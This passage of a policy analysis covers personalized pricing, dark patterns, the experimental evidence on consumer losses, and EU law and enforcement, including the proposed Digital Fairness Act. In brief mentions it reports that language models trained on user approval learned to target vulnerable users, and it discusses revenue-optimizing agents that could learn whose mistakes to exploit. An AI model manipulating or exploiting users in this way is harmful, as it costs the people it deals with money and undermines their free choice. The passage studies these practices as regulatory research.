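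Setting one price per trip, without using data about the rider, reduced consumer surplus by about a third and nearly tripled the platform's profit. Adding personalized prices reduced consumer surplus by only another 2–3%, while raising the platform's profit by 8% and drivers' profits by 13%. About 62.5% of riders gained from personalization. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and fell by about half for the least sensitive.

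The economists also tried offering every rider the same menu of options, with higher prices for faster pickups. Compared with one price per trip, this left consumers slightly better off and gave the platform most of the extra profit it could have made by personalizing prices based on riders' willingness to wait. Such a menu is second-degree price discrimination and needs no personal data.

ZipRecruiter and Liftago had unusual room to raise prices because neither had been using its full market power. At both companies, personalization benefited about six in ten customers but left customers as a whole worse off. Neither study shows what happens when several rivals personalize prices at once, the situation in which Rhodes and Zhou expect the largest benefits.

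### How common are personalized prices?

Dubé and Misra wrote in 2022 that the extent of personalized pricing was unknown. Sellers often disguise personalized prices as discounts sent through an app or by email, and a shopper rarely sees what anyone else pays.

At a 2018 OECD meeting, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that 6% of prices in the markets it had examined differed between shoppers, with an average gap of under 1.6%, according to the Chinese competition law scholar Wang Xiaoye (王晓晔, 2026) in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*. Wang adds that the authority covered few markets and considered only one characteristic of the shoppers, although sellers may combine several. The European Commission told the same meeting that most online price changes were dynamic.

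Other early figures look higher but measure different things. Rhodes and Zhou cite a 2014 study that found personalization on 9 of 16 shopping sites, but it counted steering as well as prices. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 Deloitte survey of 500 companies that already used AI for personalization, 40% of which used it for real-time promotions and pricing. That sample is weak evidence about companies in general, and some of those prices may have been dynamic rather than personalized.

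More recent work suggests that personalized pricing, or at least the ability to do it, is spreading. A 2024 study cited by Rhodes and Zhou linked growing use of pricing algorithms to larger price differences between delivery postcodes for the same product at the same time. The FTC's pricing studies and a comparison of shoppers' prices on the grocery service Instacart, both covered in later sections, add evidence on the data sellers use and the resulting price gaps. These studies define and measure personalization differently, so together they don't establish a trend. But the UK figures are poor evidence that personalized prices are rare today. They predate current AI agents, and much of the cost of personalizing is a one-time investment in data and software, so cheaper tools should bring in more sellers.

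### Is efficiency the wrong measure?

Wang thinks that measuring harm by adding up gains and losses, as this section has done so far, misses what is wrong with personalized prices. She argues that people buying the same product at the same time and place are entitled to the same price, whatever their income. She accepts student and senior discounts because everyone can see who receives them and why. When personalized prices are secret, customers can't judge whether they have been treated fairly. Even if 60% of them pay less, she writes, the other 40% will feel strongly that they have been wronged.

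She also dismisses the economists' findings as products of models, which is only partly right. The revenue came from real companies that paid ZipRecruiter's personalized prices, but the consumer surplus was an estimate. Her claim that personalized prices take the customer's whole surplus is too strong. Even with all its data, ZipRecruiter would have made only about 30% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of its customers.

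Dubé and Misra accept that only a single price satisfies the "no envy" standard of fairness, which requires that no customer prefer someone else's deal. But they warn that insisting on a single price could reduce both the number of customers served and consumer surplus. Market A shows how a single price can exclude people. ZipRecruiter is a weaker example because, by Dubé and Misra's own estimate, its best single price left customers with more total surplus than personalized prices did.

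Their better argument is that judging fairness should include looking at who gains. When they used a measure that gives extra weight to customers with little surplus, uncapped personalization scored 1% or 39% higher than the $327 price, depending on the weight. CCIA makes a similar case for shops, arguing that price-sensitive customers are often poorer. This can justify some personalized prices, but it depends on the link between price sensitivity and need, and maximizing revenue does not require an agent to preserve that link.

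Another reply is to count unfairness as a loss to consumers. In *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (2026), Su and Li assume that customers who pay more than others suffer a loss of $\gamma(p_H-p_L)$, where $p_H$ is the higher price, $p_L$ is the lower one, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much they mind. In market A with $\gamma=0.2$, the $100 customers will pay only $90 when others pay $40, because the $50 gap adds a loss of $10. The seller's profit from personalizing drops from $500 to $450, still above the $400 from a single price. If $\gamma$ is above 0.5, personalizing earns less than a single price. Su and Li use this to explain why some platforms avoid price discrimination, especially those that earn a lot from merchants and need to keep their shoppers.

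This protects only customers who know about the price gap. A seller that hides the gap avoids the cost of upsetting customers, which supports Wang's demand for transparency. The model also doesn't answer her main objection, that customers have a right to equal treatment, because Su and Li treat customers' displeasure as a cost that a large enough profit can outweigh.

The fairness view is easier to write into a constraint, because an agent can check whether it is offering two people the same product at different prices without knowing what either is willing to pay. But a ban on such differences would also stop the agent from selling to the five customers in market A who would otherwise go without.

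### What a constraint aimed at harm would need to know

An agent's prices alone don't show whether it is complying with a requirement to avoid harming consumers. That depends on what the company would have charged everyone without the data, which can only be estimated once the company personalizes. The measured harm is smaller when this baseline is higher, so a company that supplies its own has an incentive to choose a high one. At ZipRecruiter, the capped prices reduced customers' surplus by 2% compared with a single price of $327, but by 11% compared with the $249 that the company actually chose, and no customer gained compared with the old $99 price.

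The agent also needs information about its rivals, including whether they personalize prices and how much its own customers like the rivals' products. Its sales records contain little of this. Lawmakers have to decide whether harm means a fall in total surplus, a loss to poorer customers or a loss to anyone at all, since more data won't settle that.

Banning certain data may not reduce the harm, though it would be simpler. Dubé and Misra tested 62 combinations of the six kinds of information ZipRecruiter held, and all of them left customers with less total surplus than the best single price. But using more information was sometimes better for customers than using less. When the model could use only the job benefits a firm offered, customers did worse than when it could also use the type of company and the number of openings. A price cap worked much better in this case, though Dubé and Misra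 don't claim that it would elsewhere.

All these calculations also assume that what people will pay reflects what the product is worth to them. If an agent persuades a customer to pay $100 for something worth $40 to them, the customer loses $60, and that loss doesn't appear in the agent's sales data.

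## How much do dark patterns cost consumers, and which consumers?

Suppose a subscription plan is worth $60 to a customer. The shop falsely tells them that it is almost sold out, so they pay $100 and lose $40. A personalized price can't cause such a loss on its own. At worst, the customer pays exactly what the product is worth to them, as in markets A and B, and breaks even.

Personalized prices in market A brought in new buyers. Here, more sales to other people would not make up for the deceived customer's $40 loss, and the seller could have made those sales without deception. The deception can also reduce the combined welfare of seller and customer. If the plan costs $70 to supply, an honest shop would not have sold it to this customer. The false notice earns the seller $30 but costs the customer $40, for a combined loss of $10.

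In 2019, Bar-Gill, a law professor at Harvard, distinguished between the part of willingness to pay that comes from what people want and the part that comes from what they wrongly believe. He argues that prices based on people's preferences hurt consumers but increase efficiency, while prices based on false beliefs that inflate demand hurt consumers more and may reduce efficiency. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), he describes the second case as paying more "just because I suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do".

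### Experiments on sign-ups

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) presents two experiments that Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri ran on large samples of American adults. In the first, participants answered questions about privacy and then learned that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. They could accept or decline the plan.

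On a plain screen, 11% accepted. With a mild dark pattern, 26% did. This version offered the choices "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who picked the second had to state that they did not wish to protect their data. An aggressive version added more screens of text with ten-second countdowns, and 42% accepted, or 37% if people who quit the survey count as declining. Of those who saw the aggressive version, 12.8% expressed anger, compared with 5.7% for the plain screen. The mild version produced almost no more anger than the plain screen, which is why Strahilevitz considers mild designs the most insidious.

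The second experiment tested individual designs on 3,777 people. The clearest evidence of mistakes, as opposed to persuasion, came from a confusing question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of those who saw it answered yes, which signed them up, but only half of these people knew that they had accepted. Price had no statistically significant effect on acceptance, which was 19.8% when the plan cost $8.99 a month after the trial and 17.3% when it cost $38.99.

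Other designs had less effect. Luguri and Strahilevitz reported in their 2021 article on the experiments that "must act now" messages did not make people more likely to sign up. But *SusBench* (2025), which tests how AI agents respond to dark patterns, cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. The false notice in the opening example might therefore work in some shops but not others.

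A field experiment on cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask to track a visitor, also found large differences between designs. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the banners they saw on real websites. Hiding the options behind an extra click increased consent the most, and purely visual changes had smaller effects. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern, so a high acceptance rate alone is not evidence of manipulation.

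These experiments measure people's choices rather than their losses. Nobody paid for the data protection plan, and some people who accepted it may have wanted it. The effect on choices can differ greatly from the loss to consumers. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion changed many people's choice of book, but few decided against keeping their book after learning which books were sponsored.

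### Fees that appear at checkout

Better evidence about money comes from StubHub, an American ticket resale site. In August 2015, it randomly divided several million visitors into two groups. One saw the full price from the start, while the other didn't see StubHub's fee of about 15% until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) reports that visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5% more on average, partly because they chose better seats.

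Visitors who first saw the fee at checkout were 45% less likely to complete the purchase from that page than visitors who had seen the full price from the start. But so many more of them reached checkout that StubHub still earned more.

Showing the fee late raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times, compared with about 22% among newer visitors, so experience helped only a little. After the experiment, StubHub showed everyone the fee late. Over the next three months, buyers who had already seen the fee late during the experiment spent as much as buyers seeing it late for the first time, so they had apparently not learned from one encounter to expect it.

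The 21% is extra spending, not the customers' loss. Someone who clicks on a $100 ticket, thinking that is the full price, must value it at $100 or more, so if they then pay $115, they lose at most $15. Someone who would have bought the same ticket at $115 anyway loses nothing. The fee revealed late also differs from the false notice because the customer sees the true total before paying. Customers are harmed because they choose a ticket based on the wrong price and are then reluctant to start again.

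### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

The largest sums in this literature come from subscriptions that renew automatically. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large American payment card network to study ten popular services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. They looked at what happened when a customer's card expired or was lost or stolen. Subscribers usually have to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so they have to decide whether they still want it.

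Around the time of a card replacement, the services lost subscribers about four times as fast as in other months. Einav and colleagues estimated what the services would have earned if customers had decided every month whether to stay subscribed. If people stay because they aren't paying attention, inertia raised revenue by an average of 87%, ranging from 14% to 230% across the ten services. If they stay because canceling is a nuisance, the average was 120%. Einav and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations with their data, but they think inattention probably matters more.

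At the service with the largest effect under the inattention model, people subscribed for 14.2 months on average, but would have left after 3.9 months if they had reconsidered every month. At a hypothetical $10 a month, the extra 10.3 months would cost each subscriber $103 on average. Their loss is smaller if they got some use out of those months.

Automatic renewal saves people the trouble of renewing something they want, so it isn't a dark pattern in itself. But a seller can still profit from customers who forget to cancel, without misleading them. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring customers to confirm their subscription every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that inattention generates in their model.

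Their estimates take the original subscribers and prices as given. That probably overstates the effect, because some people foresee that they will forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain ran a field experiment at a European newspaper and found that fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically. In a *Discussion* of the card study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the services' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but adds that we can't tell how bad this is until we know why they don't cancel.

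### Which customers lose the most?

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns had the largest effect on people with the least education.

| Education | Accepted without a dark pattern | Accepted with a dark pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

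Even with dark patterns in place, the least educated group accepted the plan less often than the others. The effect on this group shows only in comparison with people who saw a plain screen, so a company that looked only at its sign-ups would miss it. Education was not a reliable predictor everywhere. In the first experiment, after accounting for income and other characteristics, it mattered for the mild design but not for the aggressive one.

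Other studies find weaker links with the usual signs of vulnerability. In 2020, Di Geronimo and colleagues found no connection between people's ability to spot dark patterns and their age, employment or education, although someone can spot a trick and still give in to it. Einav and colleagues found that subscribers' inertia did not differ meaningfully with the demographics of the neighborhood where they mostly shopped. Inertia was greater among the roughly 1.4% of subscribers who had used a card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These subscribers were less attentive to their subscriptions, and the ratio of what services earned from them to what fully attentive customers would have paid was 75% larger on average.

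Companies hold this kind of behavioral data, and an AI agent with purchase histories can find the people who make costly mistakes in every age group. A regulator who looks at age or education may therefore find little sign of targeting.

### What a seller does when it can identify mistakes

*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) analyzes what happens when firms use data to predict who will make mistakes. In its example, which uses unrealistic amounts to keep the arithmetic simple, a bank chooses an account fee and a fee for each dollar overdrawn. An account without overdrafts is worth $3 to every customer, and serving customers costs the bank nothing. Careful customers overdraw only when the convenience is worth the fee. Naive customers expect to do the same, but they mistime their bills and overdraw by another $2, which does them no good.

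Suppose a bank has no competitors, half its customers are naive and half are careful, and it can't tell them apart. It earns the most by charging $3.50 for an account and $1 per dollar overdrawn. Careful customers overdraw by $1 and pay $4.50 in total, which is what the account is worth to them. Naive customers overdraw by $3 and pay $6.50 for the same benefit, so they lose $2.

If the bank can identify the naive customers, it offers them a cheaper account at $3 and doubles the overdraft fee to $2. They sign up because they expect never to overdraw at that price, but they overdraw by $2, pay $7 in total and lose $4. The careful customers pay $5 for an account with free overdrafts and still break even. For every extra dollar the naive customers lose, the bank gains only 50 cents. The other 50 cents is wasted because the $2 fee deters naive customers from overdrafts that would have been useful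 to them.

The result reverses if the heavy users overdraw because they value the convenience. A bank that can identify them then eliminates the overdraft fee for everyone and charges heavy users a higher account fee instead, which increases the total gains. But the two kinds of heavy user overdraw by the same amount at any given fee, so their overdraft records look identical.

Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, in their model, using data about naivety never makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But it doesn't always reduce the total gains. With mobile phone plans, careful customers may skip useful calls to avoid a charge for extra minutes. If the company can identify them, it has no reason to impose that charge on them, so they can make the calls. With worthless extras such as rust-proofing on a new car, the data doesn't change the total gains, because the dealer offers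 the extras to everyone anyway and only naive buyers accept.

*Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) applies the distinction to algorithms more generally. The same predictions can help one customer and harm another. An algorithm that knows someone has diabetes can tell them about a product that suits their condition. But when people lack information or have behavioral biases, an algorithm can use its predictions against them. For example, a gym's agent could find people who overestimate how often they will exercise and sell them annual memberships, without saying anything false.

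An agent can also exploit consumers' mistakes by steering them toward certain products. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model a platform that repeatedly offers one of several products to a user who only slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. According to Brookings' summary, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the platform uses the experiences of similar users to learn which products are glossy before the customer does.

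A platform's better knowledge of product quality can help or harm customers, depending on how long they are fooled by products that look better than they are. If the illusion fades quickly, the platform can't profit from it for long, and its knowledge helps the customer. If the illusion persists, the platform profits more by showing these products, and the customer is worse off. A larger catalog increases the harm because it contains more of them.

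### Does competition give the money back?

Heidhues and Kőszegi's example partly supports a common objection, that competition returns these profits to customers. On this view, banks that make money from overdrafts will compete for new customers with cheaper accounts, as phone companies do with cheap handsets. The table gives each customer's net gain or loss, again with half the customers naive.

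| | Same offer to everyone | Separate offers |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, careful customer | $0 | $0 |
| One bank, naive customer | −$2 | −$4 |
| Competing banks, careful customer | $5.50 | $5 |
| Competing banks, naive customer | $3.50 | $3 |

When competing banks make everyone the same offer, they keep the $1 overdraft fee and pay each new customer $2 to open an account. This returns all the profit to customers, but it shifts money from naive customers to careful ones. Careful customers end up with $5.50, which is more than the $5 they would have if nobody made mistakes, while naive customers end up with $3.50. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that people who make financial mistakes tend to have below-average incomes, so the money may flow from poorer customers to richer ones.

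When the banks can identify naive customers, both groups lose 50 cents. The naive customers pay a higher overdraft fee, and the careful ones no longer receive a share of those fees. The banks still make no profit. Competition lowers only the price customers look at, so it doesn't reduce a fee they don't expect to pay.

Returning profits from naive customers through lower prices can be wasteful. Heidhues and Kőszegi argue in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market* that these profits push the visible price of a card below the cost of providing it, so people take cards that are worth less to them than that cost. A rough calculation suggests that this waste may be very large.

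Competition may also be weaker than the objection assumes. Johnen (2015) models firms that learn from experience which of their own customers are naive. In the model, this knowledge softens competition, and a policy of sharing it with all firms makes consumers better off. A pricing agent's private records of which customers make mistakes could protect its company's profits in the same way.

On Airbnb, making hidden fees clearer also changed visible prices. Tran, Madio and colleagues found in *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms* that hosts cut cleaning fees by 2–4% after the site made those fees clearer to visitors from the EU. But hosts who charged no cleaning fee now looked cheaper by comparison, and they raised their nightly prices by 5–6%. These effects are modest, but guests who chose those listings paid more.

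### When an agent learns who makes mistakes

Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote in 2017 that there was little direct evidence of firms discriminating by naivety, although they thought it likely. A revenue-optimizing agent has the data to do so, because it has records of who let a free trial turn into a paid plan and who gave up on the fourth cancellation screen. It can then learn which offers earn the most from these customers. The language models that Williams and Carroll trained on user approval similarly learned to single out vulnerable users.

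Personalized prices and dark patterns then do more damage together than either does alone. With a personalized price and no dark patterns, the customer to whom the plan is worth $60 pays $60 and breaks even. With the false notice and a price of $70 for everyone, they buy the plan and lose $10. If the agent has learned that the notice makes this customer willing to pay $100, it can show them the notice and charge $100, and they lose $40. Another customer, to whom the plan really is worth $100, pays the same price and loses nothing, but the two purchases look the same in the agent's sales data.

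## What does EU law forbid, and how has it been enforced?

EU law forbids a false notice like the one in that last example, which tells customers that a plan is almost sold out when it isn't. It usually allows a shop to charge one customer more than another because of their data, provided the shop tells them that the price is personalized. Most of the limits on a revenue-optimizing agent come from four laws, on unfair sales practices, consumer information, online platforms and AI. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the law on unfair sales practices and restrict some personalized prices, but it is not yet law.

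### The general test of unfairness

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to almost anything a business does to sell to consumers, online or offline, with or without AI. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it is "contrary to the requirements of professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behavior of the average consumer.

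Professional diligence is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith. To count as material distortion, a practice must "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", so a slight effect isn't enough. The directive covers decisions other than purchases, including whether to cancel a contract, so it applies to the six cancellation screens.

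Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If a company directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. They do the same if the practice is likely to distort only the behavior of people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive accepts that a highly personalized practice can be judged from the viewpoint of the single person who received it. If an agent shows six screens only to the one customer in fifty who gives up easily, a court could therefore judge the practice from that customer's viewpoint, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

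In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even a reasonably observant average consumer. It kept that consumer as the legal standard. The case involved an Italian bank that had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, which the Italian competition authority considered an aggressive practice. The Court held that offering the two products together is not unfair in all circumstances. Under this ruling, a seller can't defend a dark pattern just by saying that a careful customer would have seen through it. But a regulator still has to show that a bias was likely to distort decisions in the case at hand, not just that the bias exists.

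The directive also defines misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it deceives consumers or leaves out information they need, and aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs their freedom of choice. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the trader has put up "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract, a description that fits the six screens well. Practices on the blacklist, such as falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon, are illegal even without proof that they affect consumers.

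None of these tests measures the loss of consumer surplus that economists worry about. In market B, personalized pricing takes $60 of surplus from each of two customers. But these customers know what they are paying and would also have bought at $40, so the price has not misled or pressured them. Under the Commission's guidance, traders may set their own prices if they properly inform consumers about them. Personalization can become an aggressive practice when a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance that impairs a customer's judgment. The guidance gives the example of a trader who knows that someone has a history of buying games of chance and targets them with similar offers to exploit that history.

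### Disclosing a personalized price

The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to give consumers certain information before they buy at a distance, for instance online. Since May 2022, traders must also disclose, where applicable, "that the price was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Dynamic prices are exempt unless they also involve such personalization.

The duty is narrow, since the shop doesn't have to say which data it used, whether the customer is paying more or less than others, or what the price would have been without the data. A customer in market B would see a price of $100 and a notice that it is personalized, but would not learn that most people pay $40. The notice helps customers who can look elsewhere, but does little for someone who wants this particular product and would pay $100 for it.

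### Deceptive design on platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, comes closest to a direct ban on dark patterns. It bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service", or that otherwise "materially distorts or impairs" people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Proving a breach doesn't require showing that the platform failed to exercise professional diligence, and the article protects all users, including those who aren't buying anything.

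Article 25, however, applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish material from their users or from other sellers. A company that sells only its own subscriptions on its own site is not covered, and small platforms are mostly exempt. The article also excludes any practice already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The directive covers most ways of selling to consumers, so it usually governs a false countdown clock at a checkout, even on a large marketplace.

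### Manipulation by AI systems

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI and has applied since February 2025. Two of its bans are relevant to selling. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", whether or not the technique is deceptive. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

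These bans can apply even if the company did not want a manipulative agent. The Commission's guidelines on them, first published in February 2025, recognize that a system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because training on human feedback rewarded manipulation. The models Williams and Carroll trained on user approval learned it the second way. Under Article 5(1)(b), the guidelines also discuss software that charges poorer groups more for essential services such as insurance, so that ban can cover prices as well as messages.

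The significant-harm requirement excludes many ordinary cases from the ban. The AI Act's preamble describes significant harm as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and says that harm may build up over time. A customer who gives up on the fourth cancellation screen and pays another €10 has probably not suffered significant harm, even if the company collects €2,000 from 200 such customers. The case for significant harm is stronger if the same person keeps paying for years. The preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A large company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

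### The enforcement record

These are some of the best-known European cases on personalization and manipulative design since 2022. The list is incomplete because authorities and courts in 27 countries apply these laws.

| Date | Company | Practice at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Amazon | Obstacles to canceling Prime | Promised cancellation in two clicks; no fine |
| July 2022 | Wish | Personalized prices without clear notice | Stopped personalizing prices in the EU; no fine |
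| March 2024 | Tinder | Personalized prices without clear notice | Promised to disclose them; no fine |
| May 2024 | Epic Games | Pressure on children to buy items in Fortnite | Fine of €1.125 million |
| October 2025 | Meta | Feed settings that did not last | Court order to change them |
| October 2025 | Meta | Dark patterns in the process for reporting illegal content | Preliminary finding of a breach |
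| December 2025 | X | Misleading "verified" checkmark, plus two transparency breaches | Fine of €120 million |

Two of the seven cases, Wish and Tinder, concerned personalized prices, and both were about disclosure. Wish, an online marketplace, had adjusted prices to factors such as a shopper's location and buying behavior. It dropped the practice after the Dutch consumer authority intervened. Tinder, the dating app, had charged people different prices for its premium service, with lower prices for younger users. After negotiations with the Commission and national authorities, it promised to tell users when a discount is personalized by automated means and why they are getting it, and not to vary prices by age without clearly saying so in advance. Tinder did not have to abolish its price differences, and *Tinder va devoir (mieux) expliquer les différences de prix entre utilisateurs* (Wery,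 2024) describes the outcome as a transparency requirement to explain them better. Neither case settled whether a fully disclosed personalized price can be unfair because it is too high.

One of the Meta cases concerned a personalized feed rather than a price. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen a feed without profiling back to the profiled one. An Amsterdam court held that the switching was a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice.

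In the other four cases, the company could have done the same thing without any personal data. Epic Games, for example, showed children misleading countdown clocks and messages such as "Get it now". The Dutch authority could compare the clock with how long the item really stayed on sale, without knowing what each child would pay.

The two Commission cases under Article 25 show the effect of its exclusions. One is about whether X's paid checkmark misled people into thinking X had verified an account's owner, and the other is about how Meta's users report illegal content. Neither concerns a trick at a checkout. None of the seven cases relies on Article 5 of the AI Act, which could not be enforced with fines until August 2025.

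Penalties in this group are also a weak deterrent for a company that maximizes revenue. Wish, Tinder and Amazon changed their practices without paying a fine. If a company can keep what it earned before an authority intervened, breaking the law until someone objects may be more profitable than complying.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would, according to its explanatory memorandum, turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation and add new rules for digital markets. The regulation would keep the directive's general clause and existing blacklist. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, one text would replace the 27 versions of the directive that countries have written into their own law.

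Direct application would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself. At present it coordinates national consumer authorities, as it did with Tinder, but cannot fine companies under consumer law. Under the proposal, it could fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for a widespread breach of the new digital rules. In cases national authorities handle jointly, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains.

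Article 10, on deceptive design, would forbid interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. The wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a company that sells only its own subscriptions. A breach of any of the new digital rules would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

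A new part of the blacklist would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, they include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to or change the list through delegated acts, secondary legislation that either the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the national governments) can block. This power is likely to be disputed, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Article 29 of the proposal would also ban circumvention, meaning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. It is aimed at loopholes an optimizer might find, such as replacing six short cancellation screens with three very long ones.

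Article 13 would forbid some personalized prices even if the trader discloses them. It covers prices based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Such a price would be unlawful if it is set "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Unlike the AI Act, Article 13 would not require the harm to be "significant". But it would not protect an adult who isn't vulnerable, however high the price. In market B, both customers who pay $100 could be such adults.

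Article 5(3) largely determines who counts as vulnerable. A proposed amendment would keep age and credulity, replace "mental or physical infirmity" with disability, and add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The current directive already uses that phrase, but only in listing the signs of an aggressive practice.

For the subscription agent, contract rules may matter more than price rules. Stanciuc reports that companies could no longer turn a free trial into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepts, and that they would have to send reminders before renewal and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. These rules would help people who forget to cancel, whether or not the law counts them as vulnerable.

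### Does the proposal cover AI agents?

The proposed Digital Fairness Act's specific rules on AI agents cover software that buys for consumers. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would apply to any trader who offers consumers such a system, including a retailer with its own shopping assistant. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts (such as those above a set price) or none.

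If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. Legal 500 compares this requirement to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a client.

A bookshop chatbot like the one Salvi and colleagues tested would fall under this rule if it could also place orders and its provider were paid to recommend the sponsored books. It isn't clear how much the rule would help. In their experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. A separate request for confirmation might work better because it interrupts the purchase, but they did not test one.

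Article 26 does not cover an agent that only sets a seller's prices or screens. The general rules would still apply, since they bind the trader whatever software it uses.

The proposal now goes to the Parliament and the Council, which have yet to take positions and can change any of it. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the agreed text enters into force.

### Are new rules needed?

Three retail trade associations, EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe, say the EU should first enforce the laws it has, in a joint statement carried by EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate against dark patterns, and complain that law-abiding shops would bear the costs while sellers outside the EU ignore the rules.

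They are partly right that the proposal repeats existing law. The law already treats false claims about availability as misleading, and the Consumer Rights Directive already entitles customers to a refund for extras that a shop added through a pre-ticked box. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, accepts that current law often prohibits deceptive design. But she argues that the practices spread anyway because authorities had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. She welcomes the blacklist because it gives clear boundaries.

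The Commission's own review supports her on this point. It found that laws based on broad principles leave businesses and authorities uncertain and lead to inconsistent enforcement, according to RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*. BEUC, which represents consumer organizations across Europe, cites a 2022 study for the Commission in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. The study found at least one dark pattern in 97% of the most popular websites and apps. That figure measures how common the designs are, but not how many of them break the law or how much they cost anyone. BEUC sees the existing directive as a safety net that applies in every sector but needs repair.

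Estimates of the money at stake are hard to compare. The review put the financial harm from gaps in the law at at least €7.9 billion a year, without counting lost time. The Commission now says its proposals could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, a figure Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) attributes to the new rules and the enforcement reform together. The larger figure includes the value of people's time, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, so it doesn't mean that the harm has grown.

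Critics also disagree about how far the bans should go. In May 2026, a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform regulation, called for a blacklist of manipulative, deceptive and addictive designs. The Commission's proposal blacklists deceptive designs, but for addictive features such as endless scrolling it mainly requires an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where people face so many choices that they blame the law. Farronato and colleagues found that hiding cookie options behind one extra click raises consent, which suggests that companies could weaken an off switch in the same way, although the ban on circumvention is meant to prevent this.

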